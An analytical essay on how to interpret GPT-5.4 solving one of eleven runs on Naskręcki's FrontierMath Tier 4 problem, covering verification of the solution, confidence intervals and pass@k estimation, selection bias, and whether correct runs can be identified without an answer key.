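Neither comparison settles the question for Naskręcki's problem, because GPT-5.4 used the Python tool for experiments in all eleven runs. Epoch AI could test his claim directly by starting many new runs on the problem and telling GPT-5.4, in a randomly chosen half of them, to develop a program from the outset. A mathematician could then mark the steps without knowing which runs had included the instruction.

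## How the correct solution was checked

The correct run passed three checks. Epoch AI's grading program compared its answer with the answer key, Naskręcki read the solution, and his report gave the run full marks on all seven steps. None of these checks required GPT-5.4 to prove its answer, and there is only weak public evidence that it did.

### Answer, solution and proof

A correct answer, a correct solution and a proof can be very different things, even for the simple equation y² = x³ + 1. Suppose a problem asks how many pairs (x, y) satisfy it modulo the prime p = 10,000,000,019. The answer is p.

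One solver tests the primes 5, 11 and 17 by computer, finds 5, 11 and 17 solutions respectively, and guesses that the number of solutions modulo a prime p is always p. The guess is false, because there are 11 solutions modulo 7, but the solver still gets all eleven digits of the answer right.

A more careful solver also tests 7, 13 and 19, and notices that the rule holds only for primes that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The prime in the problem is one of these, so this solver can correctly use the rule to get the answer, but still has only a handful of small cases as evidence for it.

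The rule can be proved with Fermat's little theorem. If p leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, then (2p − 1)/3 is a whole number. Raising x³ to that power gives x to the power 2p − 1, which equals x modulo p by the theorem. We can therefore recover x from x³, so no two numbers have the same cube modulo p, and every number has exactly one cube root. For each of the p possible values of y, exactly one x then satisfies x³ = y² − 1, which makes p pairs in total.

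All three solvers would get the same point on FrontierMath.

### Could the match have been luck?

The grading program ran the function that GPT-5.4 had submitted, and the result equalled Naskręcki's stored answer. A lucky guess is extremely unlikely. The size of the answer is secret, but suppose it is a 12-digit number just under one trillion. Three of the wrong runs submitted guesses that were 6.4–6.8% too high, so we can generously assume that a guesser knows the answer to within 7% either way. That range still contains about 140 billion whole numbers, so eleven guesses would have about a 1 in 13 billion chance of including the right one.

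These odds depend on what else the guesser knows. Someone who could show that the answer was a multiple of 1,000 would have only 140 million candidates left. The odds also depend on the size of the number, but even an eight-digit answer would leave at least 1.4 million candidates. The answer had to be very large, so it probably has more than eight digits.

GPT-5.4 submitted a program rather than a guessed number, although it had been unable to run the program at full size. It had apparently never seen the number the program would produce, so it could not have adjusted the program until the result looked plausible. The program gave the correct number the first time anyone ran it on the full problem.

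But the odds only rule out a random guess. The first solver's false rule is not random, and it gives the exact answer for about half of all primes, so a program based on a rule like that could match the answer key perfectly. Someone had to read the reasoning behind the program to find out why it worked.

### Support for the answer key

The match is also good evidence that Naskręcki's answer is right. Answer keys need such support, given how many errors Epoch AI later addressed in FrontierMath. Naskręcki reached his number through a 13-page derivation that he had never put online, and GPT-5.4 reached the same number without the key. If his answer were wrong, the model's program would have had to produce the same wrong number.

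The match is also evidence that the problem was worded correctly. If the text had asked for something slightly different from what Naskręcki intended, a model that answered it as written would probably have got a different number. This happened on one of FrontierMath's public sample problems, where Epoch AI found that several models had correctly answered a misstated question.

The two derivations were not completely independent, though. The correct run found all seven of Naskręcki's steps, so it probably took much the same route. If he had applied a theorem to a special case that it does not cover, the model could have done the same and reached the same wrong answer. They would be much less likely to make the same slip in arithmetic or programming.

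### Naskręcki's reading

Naskręcki called the solution "very nice, clean, and feels almost human" in the X post that announced the success. NDTV embedded the post in its report, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*.

Naskręcki also called the result "my personal move 37", after a move that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move, the 37th of the second game, looked like a mistake to many commentators, and professionals later studied it as a new idea. Naskręcki was probably describing how strongly the result affected him. Garry's List takes the comparison to mean that GPT-5.4 had found something new and interesting to mathematicians, but his post fits that reading less well. Move 37 became famous as a move that hardly any human would have played, whereas Naskręcki found the solution almost human.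 He also wrote that he now had a tool that understood "my idea" as well as the top experts in the field do, which suggests that he recognised his own approach in the solution.

In a longer post accompanying his report, Naskręcki wrote that he was very pleased with the solution and called it "good mathematics written in a nice way". He added that someone would have to convert it to LaTeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics, to make it truly readable. Epoch AI's rules forbid comments in the submitted code, so any explanation must have come from the rest of the model's output. By then he had also compared the run with the ten failures, and he still thought as highly of it.

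Other remarks describe the mathematics, but only vaguely. Garry's List quotes Naskręcki saying the model found a "very nice pattern" relating the arithmetic of the problem to its geometry. According to the same article, the model used its summation trick to "extrapolate a solution path" that avoided the most advanced mathematical machinery. Naskręcki did not consider this a crude shortcut. "This isn't a bad hack," he said, and he called the overall solution very impressive.

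The cube-root argument above is a complete proof, and using only elementary number theory does not make it weaker. For a large prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, a practical method of counting the solutions would need considerably more theory, so recognizing that the given prime is one of the easy ones is good mathematics.

The word "extrapolate" is more of a concern. If GPT-5.4 found a pattern in small cases and assumed that it continued, its solution lacks an argument that a proof would need. But the word comes from the article's paraphrase, not a quotation from Naskręcki, so it may mean only that the model built on the pattern.

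Few people could judge the solution better than Naskręcki, and his praise is more credible because it went against the low opinion of AI he had expressed the summer before. But he probably knew the answer was correct when he read the solution, which would have given him less reason to search for gaps. An expert can also fill in a missing step without noticing that it is missing. Naskręcki has not said how long he spent on the solution or whether he checked every step.

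Two other mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 problems gave more detail about the solutions they read. Epoch AI reports that Ken Ono gave a generally favourable review of a solution by GPT-5.2 but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, reviewed solutions to two of his problems and judged both valid, but noted that the models had used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Both men accepted the mathematics, but the grading program could not have detected the shortcomings they found. Naskręcki's posts mention no such reservations, but they do not discuss rigour.

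### What seven out of seven means

In Naskręcki's report, a step earns a full point if the run "fully discovered" it, and a run can discover a fact without proving it. The careful solver in the example above discovered the right rule about remainders from a short list of primes, and could reasonably get full marks for that step without knowing why the rule holds. Several of Naskręcki's steps allow this. For instance, the third step is to recognise that the objects belong to a special class, and a model might do so from the numbers those objects produce.

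Two remarks in the same report seem to be evidence that GPT-5.4 did not prove its answer. The first is that the correct answer came "via executable code—not analytic derivation". This could mean that the model never properly derived its method, or only that it used a program for the final calculation, which would be harmless. For example, we can add up the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 with a formula or by having a computer add them one at a time. Both methods are rigorous and give 333,833,500. A program can be part of a proof as long as the solver shows that it calculates the right thing, but the report does not indicate whether GPT-5.4 did so.

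The model also called its answer "our best guess" and wrote that it was not fully confident. This doubt may have concerned only a program that it could not test at full size, but "best guess" is an odd description for the result of a complete proof.

Naskręcki's enthusiasm and these two remarks are compatible if the model established some of the facts it needed by experiment. The official solution may use advanced theorems to show that the objects have a certain structure. GPT-5.4 could have found the same structure in small cases, assumed it held in general, and built a correct program on it. That would explain the full marks, the pattern, the absence of advanced theorems and the model's doubts. The model may instead have found an elementary proof and been unsure only about its code. The first explanation seems more likely, but we would need the transcript to be sure.

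Nobody had asked GPT-5.4 for a proof, and it would have received no extra credit for a rigorous explanation. A mathematician with the same instructions and limited resources might also stop at a well-supported formula. So any gaps in the solution don't show that the model couldn't have filled them.

A plausible but unproved step can also ruin a solution. One Tier 4 author told Epoch AI he thought models kept getting his problem wrong because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had been forced to try when he met the problem in his own research, and he had found that the truth was more subtle. If GPT-5.4 took an unproved step on Naskręcki's problem, its final number was still correct.

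The checks confirmed that GPT-5.4's answer is correct, and Naskręcki found its approach sound, but this does not show that the model had a full proof.

### The shortcut through a 2011 preprint

A solution can be correct and still avoid most of the work that made the problem hard. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved the other newly solved Tier 4 problem this way, using the 2011 preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) that the problem's author had not known about.

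Relying on a preprint does not make the solution wrong, since mathematicians use other people's theorems all the time. But the author had rated the problem as hard on the assumption that a solver would have to do all the intended work, so the success is weaker evidence that the model could have done that work by itself. The model still deserves credit for finding or remembering an obscure paper and recognizing that it applied, which is a useful skill in research. The solution also inherits any mistakes in the preprint, although the matching answer is some reassurance.

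A similar shortcut seems less likely on Naskręcki's problem, because he had never published the result and the correct run went through all seven steps of his solution. But whoever wrote the other problem had presumably also believed that no paper contained a shortcut. Naskręcki could have missed a paper too, and outsiders cannot look for one because they do not know what the problem is.

### Checks missing from the public record

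The most obvious gap is the transcript of the correct run. It is secret for the same good reason as the problem, so everyone else has to rely on Naskręcki's description.

Epoch AI could be more open about a different result from the same month because that problem was public. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate collection of problems that mathematicians had not been able to solve. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* links to the full conversation in which the model found the solution. Epoch AI then ran other models on the problem, and three solved it at least some of the time, including GPT-5.4 at the same xhigh setting used on Naskręcki's problem. Any mathematician can check those solutions for errors.

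There is also no sign of a second referee for Naskręcki's problem. When Epoch AI approved his report, it was probably checking for leaks rather than reviewing the mathematics. By contrast, the open problem involved more than one person from the start. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* reproduces the post in which an X user announced the solution. The user said that it had gone to Greg Burnham of Epoch AI for verification and that the problem's author had not yet responded.

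Another Tier 4 contributor, already bound by a non-disclosure agreement, could have given a second opinion on Naskręcki's problem without breaking secrecy. They could have read the solution without seeing Naskręcki's marks and listed the steps that lacked a justification. This would have taken perhaps a few days and answered the question that his posts leave open.

A formal proof would be a stricter test. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the solver writes the argument in a language that lets a computer check that each step follows. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. For a problem in arithmetic geometry, someone might also have to write formal definitions of the objects first. No one has announced a formal proof of Naskręcki's answer, and FrontierMath does not require one.

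The last missing check is a test on a changed version of the problem. Epoch AI tried this in January 2026 with a problem by the topologist Joel Hass. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved it, Hass suggested a different and harder formulation, which Epoch AI reports the model also solved. A memorised answer would have been useless on the new version, and a false rule that happened to work on the first would probably have failed. The second success is therefore good evidence that the model had a method that worked more generally.

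Epoch AI does not describe the new, harder version of the problem or say how many attempts the model needed. It tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand, so the model may have received this version in the same conversation as its first solution. That would make the new version easier, but it would still test whether the model could extend its method.

Repeating Hass's test with GPT-5.4 on Naskręcki's problem would take many runs. The model failed in ten of eleven attempts at the original, so a single failure on a harder version would mean very little.

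Another check would avoid the expense of running the model. Naskręcki's report mentions a "target parameter value", so the problem contains a number that he could change, much as we can change the prime p in y² = x³ + 1. GPT-5.4 submitted a program. Unless the program depends on a special feature of the original value, Naskręcki could replace that value in the code, run the program again, and compare the result with his own formula. The model had already experimented with very small values, so larger ones would be a better test.

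The first solver's rule, that the number of solutions always equals p, is wrong for about half of all primes. Testing it on five more primes chosen at random would therefore reveal the error about 97% of the time. Naskręcki has not reported running the program on other values.

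## What one success in eleven says about the success rate

GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's problem in one of eleven runs, or 9.1%. Its *single-run success rate*, the chance that one fresh run gives the correct answer, could be quite different, because eleven runs are too few to measure it well. Rates from about 0.2% to 41% are compatible with the result. GPT-5.4 very probably fails on this problem more often than it succeeds, but we can't tell whether it succeeds once in five runs or once in 200.

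### What eleven runs can measure

Language models generate each token partly at random, so two runs on the same problem soon produce different text. We can treat the runs as tosses of a weighted coin, where heads is a correct answer and p is the unknown chance of heads.

Naskręcki reports that the runs were independent and the conditions identical, so the eleven attempts can be treated as repeated trials with the same success rate. If later runs had built on earlier ones, a success would make a fresh run look more capable than it is. If one run had been given a much larger token budget, 1 in 11 would be an average of two different rates and might not match either.

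The wrong runs made some similar mistakes, but the runs can still be independent, just as a loaded die tends to land on the same face although no throw affects the next. GPT-5.4's tendencies, good and bad, help determine p.

To find the plausible range for p, we rule out values that would make the result very surprising. If p were 50%, GPT-5.4 would get at most one run in eleven right only 0.6% of the time. At 41% this would happen 2.5% of the time, which is where statisticians conventionally put the upper end of the range. The lower end is 0.23%, because at that rate eleven runs would produce at least one success only 2.5% of the time. The range from 0.23% to 41% is a 95% confidence interval. If we repeated the whole experiment many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

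A simpler formula gives the range as p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of runs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses it for scores on MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, and it works well when a score averages many answers. For one success in eleven, it gives a range from −8% to 26%. A success rate can't be negative, and the upper end is too low.

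*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this formula for small samples and recommends two alternatives. The Wilson interval gives 1.6% to 38%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely gives 2.1% to 38%. The methods roughly agree on the upper end, but their lower ends differ by a factor of nine.

Testers often use even fewer runs per problem. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, gave each model four tries at every competition question. To check that four were enough, they collected 100 solutions per problem from each of several models and calculated 25 separate scores for each model, each based on four solutions per problem. The scores varied little, but each covered a whole competition, where good and bad luck on individual problems largely cancel out.

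With a single problem, only more runs can make the estimated success rate more precise. Measuring a rate near 9% to within three percentage points would take about 350 runs. At OpenAI's list price for output, those runs would cost at most about $5,300, assuming each used its full million tokens.

### At least one success, or success every time

Suppose that p really is 1/11. Each run then fails with probability 10/11, and ten independent runs all fail with probability (10/11)¹⁰, or 39%. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is therefore 61%. In general, the chance of at least one success in k runs is

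pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The chance that all k runs succeed is p^k, which researchers write as pass^k. With p = 1/11, two runs would both be correct about 0.8% of the time. Adding runs lowers this chance but raises the chance that at least one run succeeds.

The table shows both measures at four rates: the two ends of the confidence interval, the observed rate, and 2% as an example of a low rate.

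| True rate p | At least one success in ten runs | Two runs both correct | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 2% | 0.0005% | about 1,300 |
| 2% | 18% | 0.04% | 149 |
| 9.1% | 61% | 0.8% | 32 |
| 41% | 99.5% | 17% | 6 |

Because p is so uncertain, someone who wanted GPT-5.4 to solve the problem again might need six runs or more than a thousand.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends looking at both measures, because a high pass@k with a low pass^k suggests that success depends heavily on chance. It also criticises the common practice of testing a model only once. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, failed Naskręcki's problem in the one run Epoch AI reported. Even a model with a 50% success rate would have an even chance of failing a single run, so this failure doesn't show that Pro is worse at the problem than GPT-5.4.

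Pass@k is appropriate when someone can pick out the correct answer among the k, as Epoch AI could with its answer key. A user who asks once needs to know p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and one who relies on the model repeatedly needs p to be very high. Even a 50% chance of ten correct answers in a row requires a p of about 93%, according to the formula for repeated success in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026).

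### Why the standard estimate is 91%

The usual method of estimating pass@k gives 91% for ten runs, much higher than the 61% above. The method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs. They had it write 200 programs for each task and counted the correct ones. If c of n attempts are correct, their estimate is

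1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no correct one.

For Naskręcki's problem, n is 11, c is 1 and k is 10. There are eleven ways to choose ten of the runs, each leaving out a different one. Ten of those groups include the Final run, which was the only success, so the estimate is 10/11, or 91%.

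If the true success rate is exactly 1/11, ten new runs have a 61% chance of including at least one success. The 91% is the chance that ten runs picked at random from the eleven already made include the one we know is correct. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also distinguishes groups of observed runs from the future attempts whose success they are meant to estimate.

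The standard method is still correct on average. Imagine many laboratories that each run the model eleven times, with a true rate of 1/11:

- 35% of them see no success and estimate pass@10 at zero.
- 39% see exactly one success and estimate it at 91%.
- 26% see two or more and estimate it at 100%.

The average of these estimates equals the true value of 61%, although no single laboratory's estimate is close to it. If each laboratory instead put its observed rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, the average would be only 47%, which is why Chen and colleagues advise against doing so. Their method works well for an average over many problems, where the errors tend to cancel, but it gives a poor forecast for a single problem with eleven runs.

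### Rates differ widely between problems

A model's score on a benchmark is also a poor guide to its success rate on a particular problem. GPT-5.4 solved 13 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in a single run, or 27%. With a 27% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 46 of them at least once in ten runs. It solved 18, so its success rate on most of the other 30 must be far below 27%.

Epoch AI studied this pattern in October 2025 with an older model, GPT-5. It ran the model 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, on a medium reasoning setting. The share of problems solved at least once rose slowly:

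| Number of runs | Solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

GPT-5 evidently solved some problems in most runs and others almost never. Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer newly solved problems than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that the share of problems solved at least once would level off below 50%. If GPT-5 had had the same 29% chance on every problem, two runs would have solved about half the benchmark and 32 runs practically all of it.

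Epoch AI then picked ten problems at random from those that no model had solved, and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each. It failed all 1,000 times, so its average success rate on them was very probably below 0.3%, though not necessarily zero.

A very low success rate can still reflect some ability. In an example from Epoch AI, a model has a 50% chance of getting each of a problem's ten steps right. It gets all ten right about once in 1,000 runs, so it would need 709 runs for an even chance of solving the problem. Epoch AI would still count the problem as within the model's reach.

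If we apply the same rough model to the seven steps of Naskręcki's solution, a 71% chance of success on each step gives an overall success rate of about 1 in 11. Raising the chance to 90% per step raises the overall rate to 48%, so modest improvements on individual steps can make a rare success frequent. However, the real steps were not equally difficult. Five runs found the first step in full, while only one found the last.

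Epoch AI also expected later models to reliably solve many of the problems that current models solved only occasionally, and scores did rise steeply in 2026.

### The effect of selecting a success

The case is known because GPT-5.4 succeeded, so the observed success rate is a biased estimate of the true one. If all eleven runs had failed, Naskręcki would have had no success to announce on X, and his problem would have remained one of many unsolved ones.

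Suppose GPT-5.4's true success rate on some problem is 2%. It would still solve the problem at least once in eleven runs about 20% of the time, and the observed rate would then be at least 1 in 11. Across many such problems, the ones with a success would show an average rate of about 10%, so anyone who heard only about those would overestimate the model's success rate fivefold.

Choosing the problem because the model solved it mostly affects the lower end of the confidence interval. We ruled out rates below 0.2% because even one success in eleven attempts would be surprising at such rates, but a problem chosen for its success always has at least one. The upper end hardly changes, because the selection doesn't explain the ten failures. The result is therefore still strong evidence against a rate of 50%, but much weaker evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

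The best way to correct the one-in-eleven rate is to include the problems that GPT-5.4 failed to solve. Ten additional runs on each of about 29 unsolved problems produced one new success in about 290 attempts, a rate of about 0.3%. Epoch AI does not report this rate, which is inferred from its published totals.

The 0.3% is an average over 29 problems, so it doesn't give the rate for Naskręcki's problem either. GPT-5.4 might have had a 0.3% chance on all 29, or a 10% chance on his and almost none on the others. Either way, we would expect about one success in 290 tries. Many cases in between are also possible. For example, if just five of the 29 problems had a true rate of 2%, there would be a 64% chance of at least one new success.

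More runs on this problem alone would help distinguish these possibilities. Ten new runs would have a 3% chance of producing at least one more success if the success rate were 0.3%, and a 65% chance if it were 10%. The earlier success would not bias the new results, because we would have chosen the problem before seeing them.

Epoch AI did avoid another source of bias by giving every problem the same ten additional runs, so the number of runs did not depend on when a success came. If testers instead ran a model until it succeeded and then divided one by the number of runs, a true success rate of 2% would produce an average estimate of 8%.

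### Tao's criticism

The mathematician Terence Tao has criticised the way people report AI successes in mathematics. In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he discussed AI attempts at the Erdős problems, more than 1,000 questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. AI had helped to solve about 50 of them, which looked amazing on social media. But Tao said that with enough attempts "you just pick the winners", and that systematic studies found a success rate of perhaps 1% or 2% on any given problem.

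The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported similar figures in January from a database of AI attempts compiled by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven. At a rate of 1%, a model that tried 600 open problems once each would solve about six, which would be a real contribution to mathematics. But a mathematician who gave the same model a single problem should expect it to fail.

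Tao (2026) returned to the subject in August, writing in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that "successes are announced and failures are not" and that reports often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help. He cited First Proof as an example of a controlled test. In its second round, for seven of ten research problems, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade. That count is also a best-of-several result, so it doesn't mean any one system would solve seven.

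Naskręcki's case largely avoids Tao's main objection. His report covers the ten failures as well as the success, and Epoch AI stated how many additional runs it had made. Readers need this information to estimate a success rate. However, Epoch AI's announcement omits how often GPT-5.4 solved each of the other 17 problems that count towards its pass@10 score. Those counts would show whether a single success in ten runs was common or unusual.

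Adamczewski and Bloom responded to Tao's criticism in *FrontierMath Erdős* with a test on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. They describe announced solutions without the failed attempts as "a numerator without a denominator". GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, resolved two of the 68 with one attempt at each, and five over all their attempts, including less systematic ones with larger budgets. The table compares its record on those five with GPT-5.4's on Naskręcki's problem, using the same exact method for the intervals.

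| Problem | Successful attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős 74 | 6 of 6 | 54% to 100% |
| Erdős 126 | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| Erdős 1 | 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% |
| Erdős 548 | 1 of 3 | 0.8% to 91% |
| Erdős 571 | 1 of 3 | 0.8% to 91% |
| Naskręcki's problem (GPT-5.4) | 1 of 11 | 0.2% to 41% |

The Erdős intervals are rough because the attempts differed in budget and setup. They still show that it takes many attempts to establish reliability, since even six successes in six attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 54%.

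Adamczewski and Bloom also report that GPT-6 Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, two to five at each, and resolved none of them. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures it resolved.

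## Whether the correct run could be recognised without the answer key

Epoch AI found the correct run by comparing the eleven answers with Naskręcki's own. A mathematician who put an open question to GPT-5.4 eleven times would have no known answer to check against. On Naskręcki's problem, a vote among the runs would have chosen a wrong answer, and the model's stated confidence would have been little help. A careful user could have narrowed the eleven submissions to six, but choosing among those would have required further tests or an expert's time.

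### Taking a vote

The simplest method, accepting the most common answer, would not have identified the correct run. It works when the wrong runs give different answers, so that only the correct one recurs. Here, only one of the eleven runs gave the correct number and two answered zero, so the correct number could not have been the most common answer, whatever the five wrong programs returned.

A vote over more runs might still have picked the wrong answer. If the true rates matched the observed ones, 1,100 runs would produce about 100 correct answers and 200 zeros, and the vote would almost certainly be wrong. But eleven runs are too few to tell whether zero is more common than the correct answer, so a larger vote could also have come out right.

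The three guesses lie within about 0.4% of one another, so a user might also take their closeness as confirmation of a wrong answer.

Exact agreement on a large number is better evidence, because two runs would hardly ever produce the same twelve-digit number by accident, though they could share a mistake. GPT-5.4 would need an average of 22 runs to find the correct answer twice at a success rate of 1 in 11, and 100 runs at a rate of 2%.

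### Asking the model how sure it is

The model expressed considerable doubt in all eleven runs, and the correct one included the sentence "I'm not fully confident". Naskręcki concludes that the model's self-calibration is poor.

GPT-5.4's doubts about its answer were justified in ten of the eleven runs, so calibration is not the problem. To recognise the correct answer, a user would have needed the doubts to be weaker for that answer than for the others, and Naskręcki reports no such difference. Similarly, if it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the forecast to choose a day for a picnic. Naskręcki doesn't say whether he measured how strong the doubts were, so asking GPT-5.4 for a percentage in each run might still have revealed a difference.

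He gives four reasons for the doubts. The model could not run its code at full size, it was running short of tokens, errors could build up over many steps, and some of the small cases gave odd results. The first three could apply to a correct run as much as to a wrong one. The odd results could be a more useful warning, because they may mean that the method is wrong.

### Keeping only the programs

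Six of the eleven submissions were programs, including the correct one, and Naskręcki calls submitting code "a strong positive signal". A random choice among the programs would have a 1 in 6 chance of being correct, compared with 1 in 11 among all submissions.

But he found this rule after he knew which run was correct. With only one success, it is easy to find a rule that favours it. For example, four runs each used three strategies, and the correct run was one of them. Keeping only those four would have raised the odds to 1 in 4, but nobody had a reason to choose that rule in advance.

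There are better reasons to discard the other five submissions. The problem requires an exact value, and an estimate based on small cases has almost no chance of being exact. The two answers of zero came from arguments that no cases satisfy the problem's conditions, which a single example would refute. A careful user could therefore have narrowed the submissions to six without knowing the correct answer.

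The user could then test the six programs. Every run had worked out some small cases by brute force, so a program that gave different values for those cases would be wrong. GPT-5.4 may have made this comparison itself, in which case the six programs would already agree on the smallest cases. But the user, who is not bound by Epoch AI's 30-second limit, could run a brute-force count for days to get larger cases, and could give slow programs time to finish. Naskręcki has not reported such a test, so we don't know how many of the five wrong programs it would have eliminated.

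### Having an expert read everything

An expert who didn't know the answer could also read the solutions, as Naskręcki did knowing it. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gives a rough idea of how long this takes. Its problems come from mathematicians who have solved them but not yet published the solutions, and experts grade the AI systems' proofs.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) recruited 30 referees for the second round, in June 2026, to grade 39 AI solutions of up to 12 pages each. Two or three referees read each solution, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard. That is about 60 working days across all the referees, or a day and a half per solution. At the same rate, six programs and their explanations would take about nine working days, and all eleven submissions about 17.

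A single reader would need less time than two or three referees, but GPT-5.4 had not written its solutions as proofs for anyone to read. First Proof's referees found that AI solutions tended to cover the routine parts in great detail and gloss over the hardest steps. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading them "kind of a painful, thankless task" in an interview for *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that some first-round solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

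### When checking is cheap

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the prime factors of 10,403 takes trial and error, but confirming that 101 × 103 = 10,403 is quick. Adamczewski and Bloom call this a *generator–verifier gap*. Naskręcki's problem does not seem to have one, because the answer is a single integer and the only sure way to check it is to derive it again.

Repeated attempts help much more when answers are easy to check. Suppose each run has a 1 in 11 chance of success. After eleven runs, a user with a perfect check has a 65% chance of getting an answer they know is correct. A user who can't check the answers and picks one at random has a 9% chance of being right, the same as after a single run.

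When correct answers are rare, a check has to reject almost all the wrong ones to be reliable. Suppose a check passes every correct answer but also passes 10% of the wrong ones. Given eleven answers, one of them correct, it would pass the correct one and, on average, one wrong one, so about half the answers it passed would be wrong. For 95% of the passed answers to be correct, the check could pass only about one wrong answer in 190. If only 2% of answers were correct, it could pass only about one wrong answer in 930.

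A correct formal proof can be recognised without an answer key. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test on open Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra proved two of the conjectures, each in only one of three attempts. A program called Comparator confirmed that each proof established exactly the stated conjecture and that every step followed, so the failed attempts gave no reason to doubt the successful ones.

Most research problems can't be checked this way. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the vast majority of open problems call for a proof of a general statement, not an object that a program can test. Formal proofs cover many more problems, but a model may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks the theorems it needs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026,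 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, three proofs were withdrawn and 14 others needed repairs.

### Using AI as the checker

AI models can also check ordinary written proofs. One procedure in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) has a model write 128 proofs of an olympiad problem and check each one 64 times, for up to 8,192 checks in the first round. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 of its checks return a usable verdict and every usable verdict is favourable.

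Requiring a proof to pass many independent checks catches flaws that a single check would usually miss. If a checker has a 5% chance of detecting a particular flaw, the proof has about a 5% chance of passing all 60 checks. But a correct proof that the checker wrongly faults 5% of the time is just as unlikely to pass. And if the checker never detects a certain kind of mistake, repeating the check won't catch it.

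Both kinds of error occurred in First Proof's second round. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI model writes a proof and another, the critic, looks for mistakes. The writer revises the proof until the critic accepts it, and then a new critic that has not seen the earlier discussion must accept it too. On one problem, the first critic accepted seven versions of an incomplete proof, and new critics rejected them all. On another, a critic accepted a proof that the referees later rejected. On a third, the critic rejected every version, although the referees judged the final one correct, needing only minor revisions.

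Schmitt and colleagues then studied the wrongly accepted proof with GPT-5.5 Pro, which had served as the critic. Given only the proof, it recommended minor revisions. After seeing the human solution, it recognised that a substantial part was missing. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a correct proof from First Proof's first round. An AI checker failed to validate that proof in three runs, and reconsidered its objections only when given a sketch of the reference solution and an assumption that specialists take for granted. A user with an open question has no reference solution to give the checker.

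### Choosing the best attempt in February 2026

First Proof began in February 2026, when its organisers posted ten questions from their own research online (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). AI companies had about a week to try them before the solutions appeared, and there were no formal rules or grading.

OpenAI used an unreleased model for its First Proof submissions. For some problems, it submitted "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment" (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). It initially believed that its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI doesn't say whether it chose that proof from several attempts. Either way, its researchers misjudged a complete written proof, which should be easier to assess than GPT-5.4's programs.

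Selecting the better of even two attempts can make a difference. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two versions of Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia. Both offered solutions to the same six problems and gave no answer to the other four. Experts judged four of the first version's solutions correct and five of the second's, though they disagreed about one of those five. Taking the better solution to each problem gave six out of six.

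Feng and colleagues chose the preferred solutions themselves and acknowledge that they drew on their expertise to do so. They write that human selection offers a "potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with the AI's ability. An automatic check had already removed one wrong solution, but three unsatisfactory ones passed. One had a critical flaw, one was inadequate, and one was based on a misreading of the question.

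### What $1,888 bought in October 2026

First Proof's third round gave each system one try at each of ten problems, with 24 hours and no human help. According to First Proof (2026), the organisers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, a system should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Under that rule, GPT-5.4's eleven submissions on Naskręcki's problem would have scored −9. If it had withheld every answer it doubted, it would have scored zero but also withheld the correct answer.

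GPT-6 Astra, asked directly, solved seven of the ten problems for a total of $36. A new version of ProofCouncil, built mainly on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Both answered all ten despite the penalty, so Astra gave three wrong answers and ProofCouncil one. The two extra correct answers cost $926 each, compared with about $5 for each of Astra's seven.

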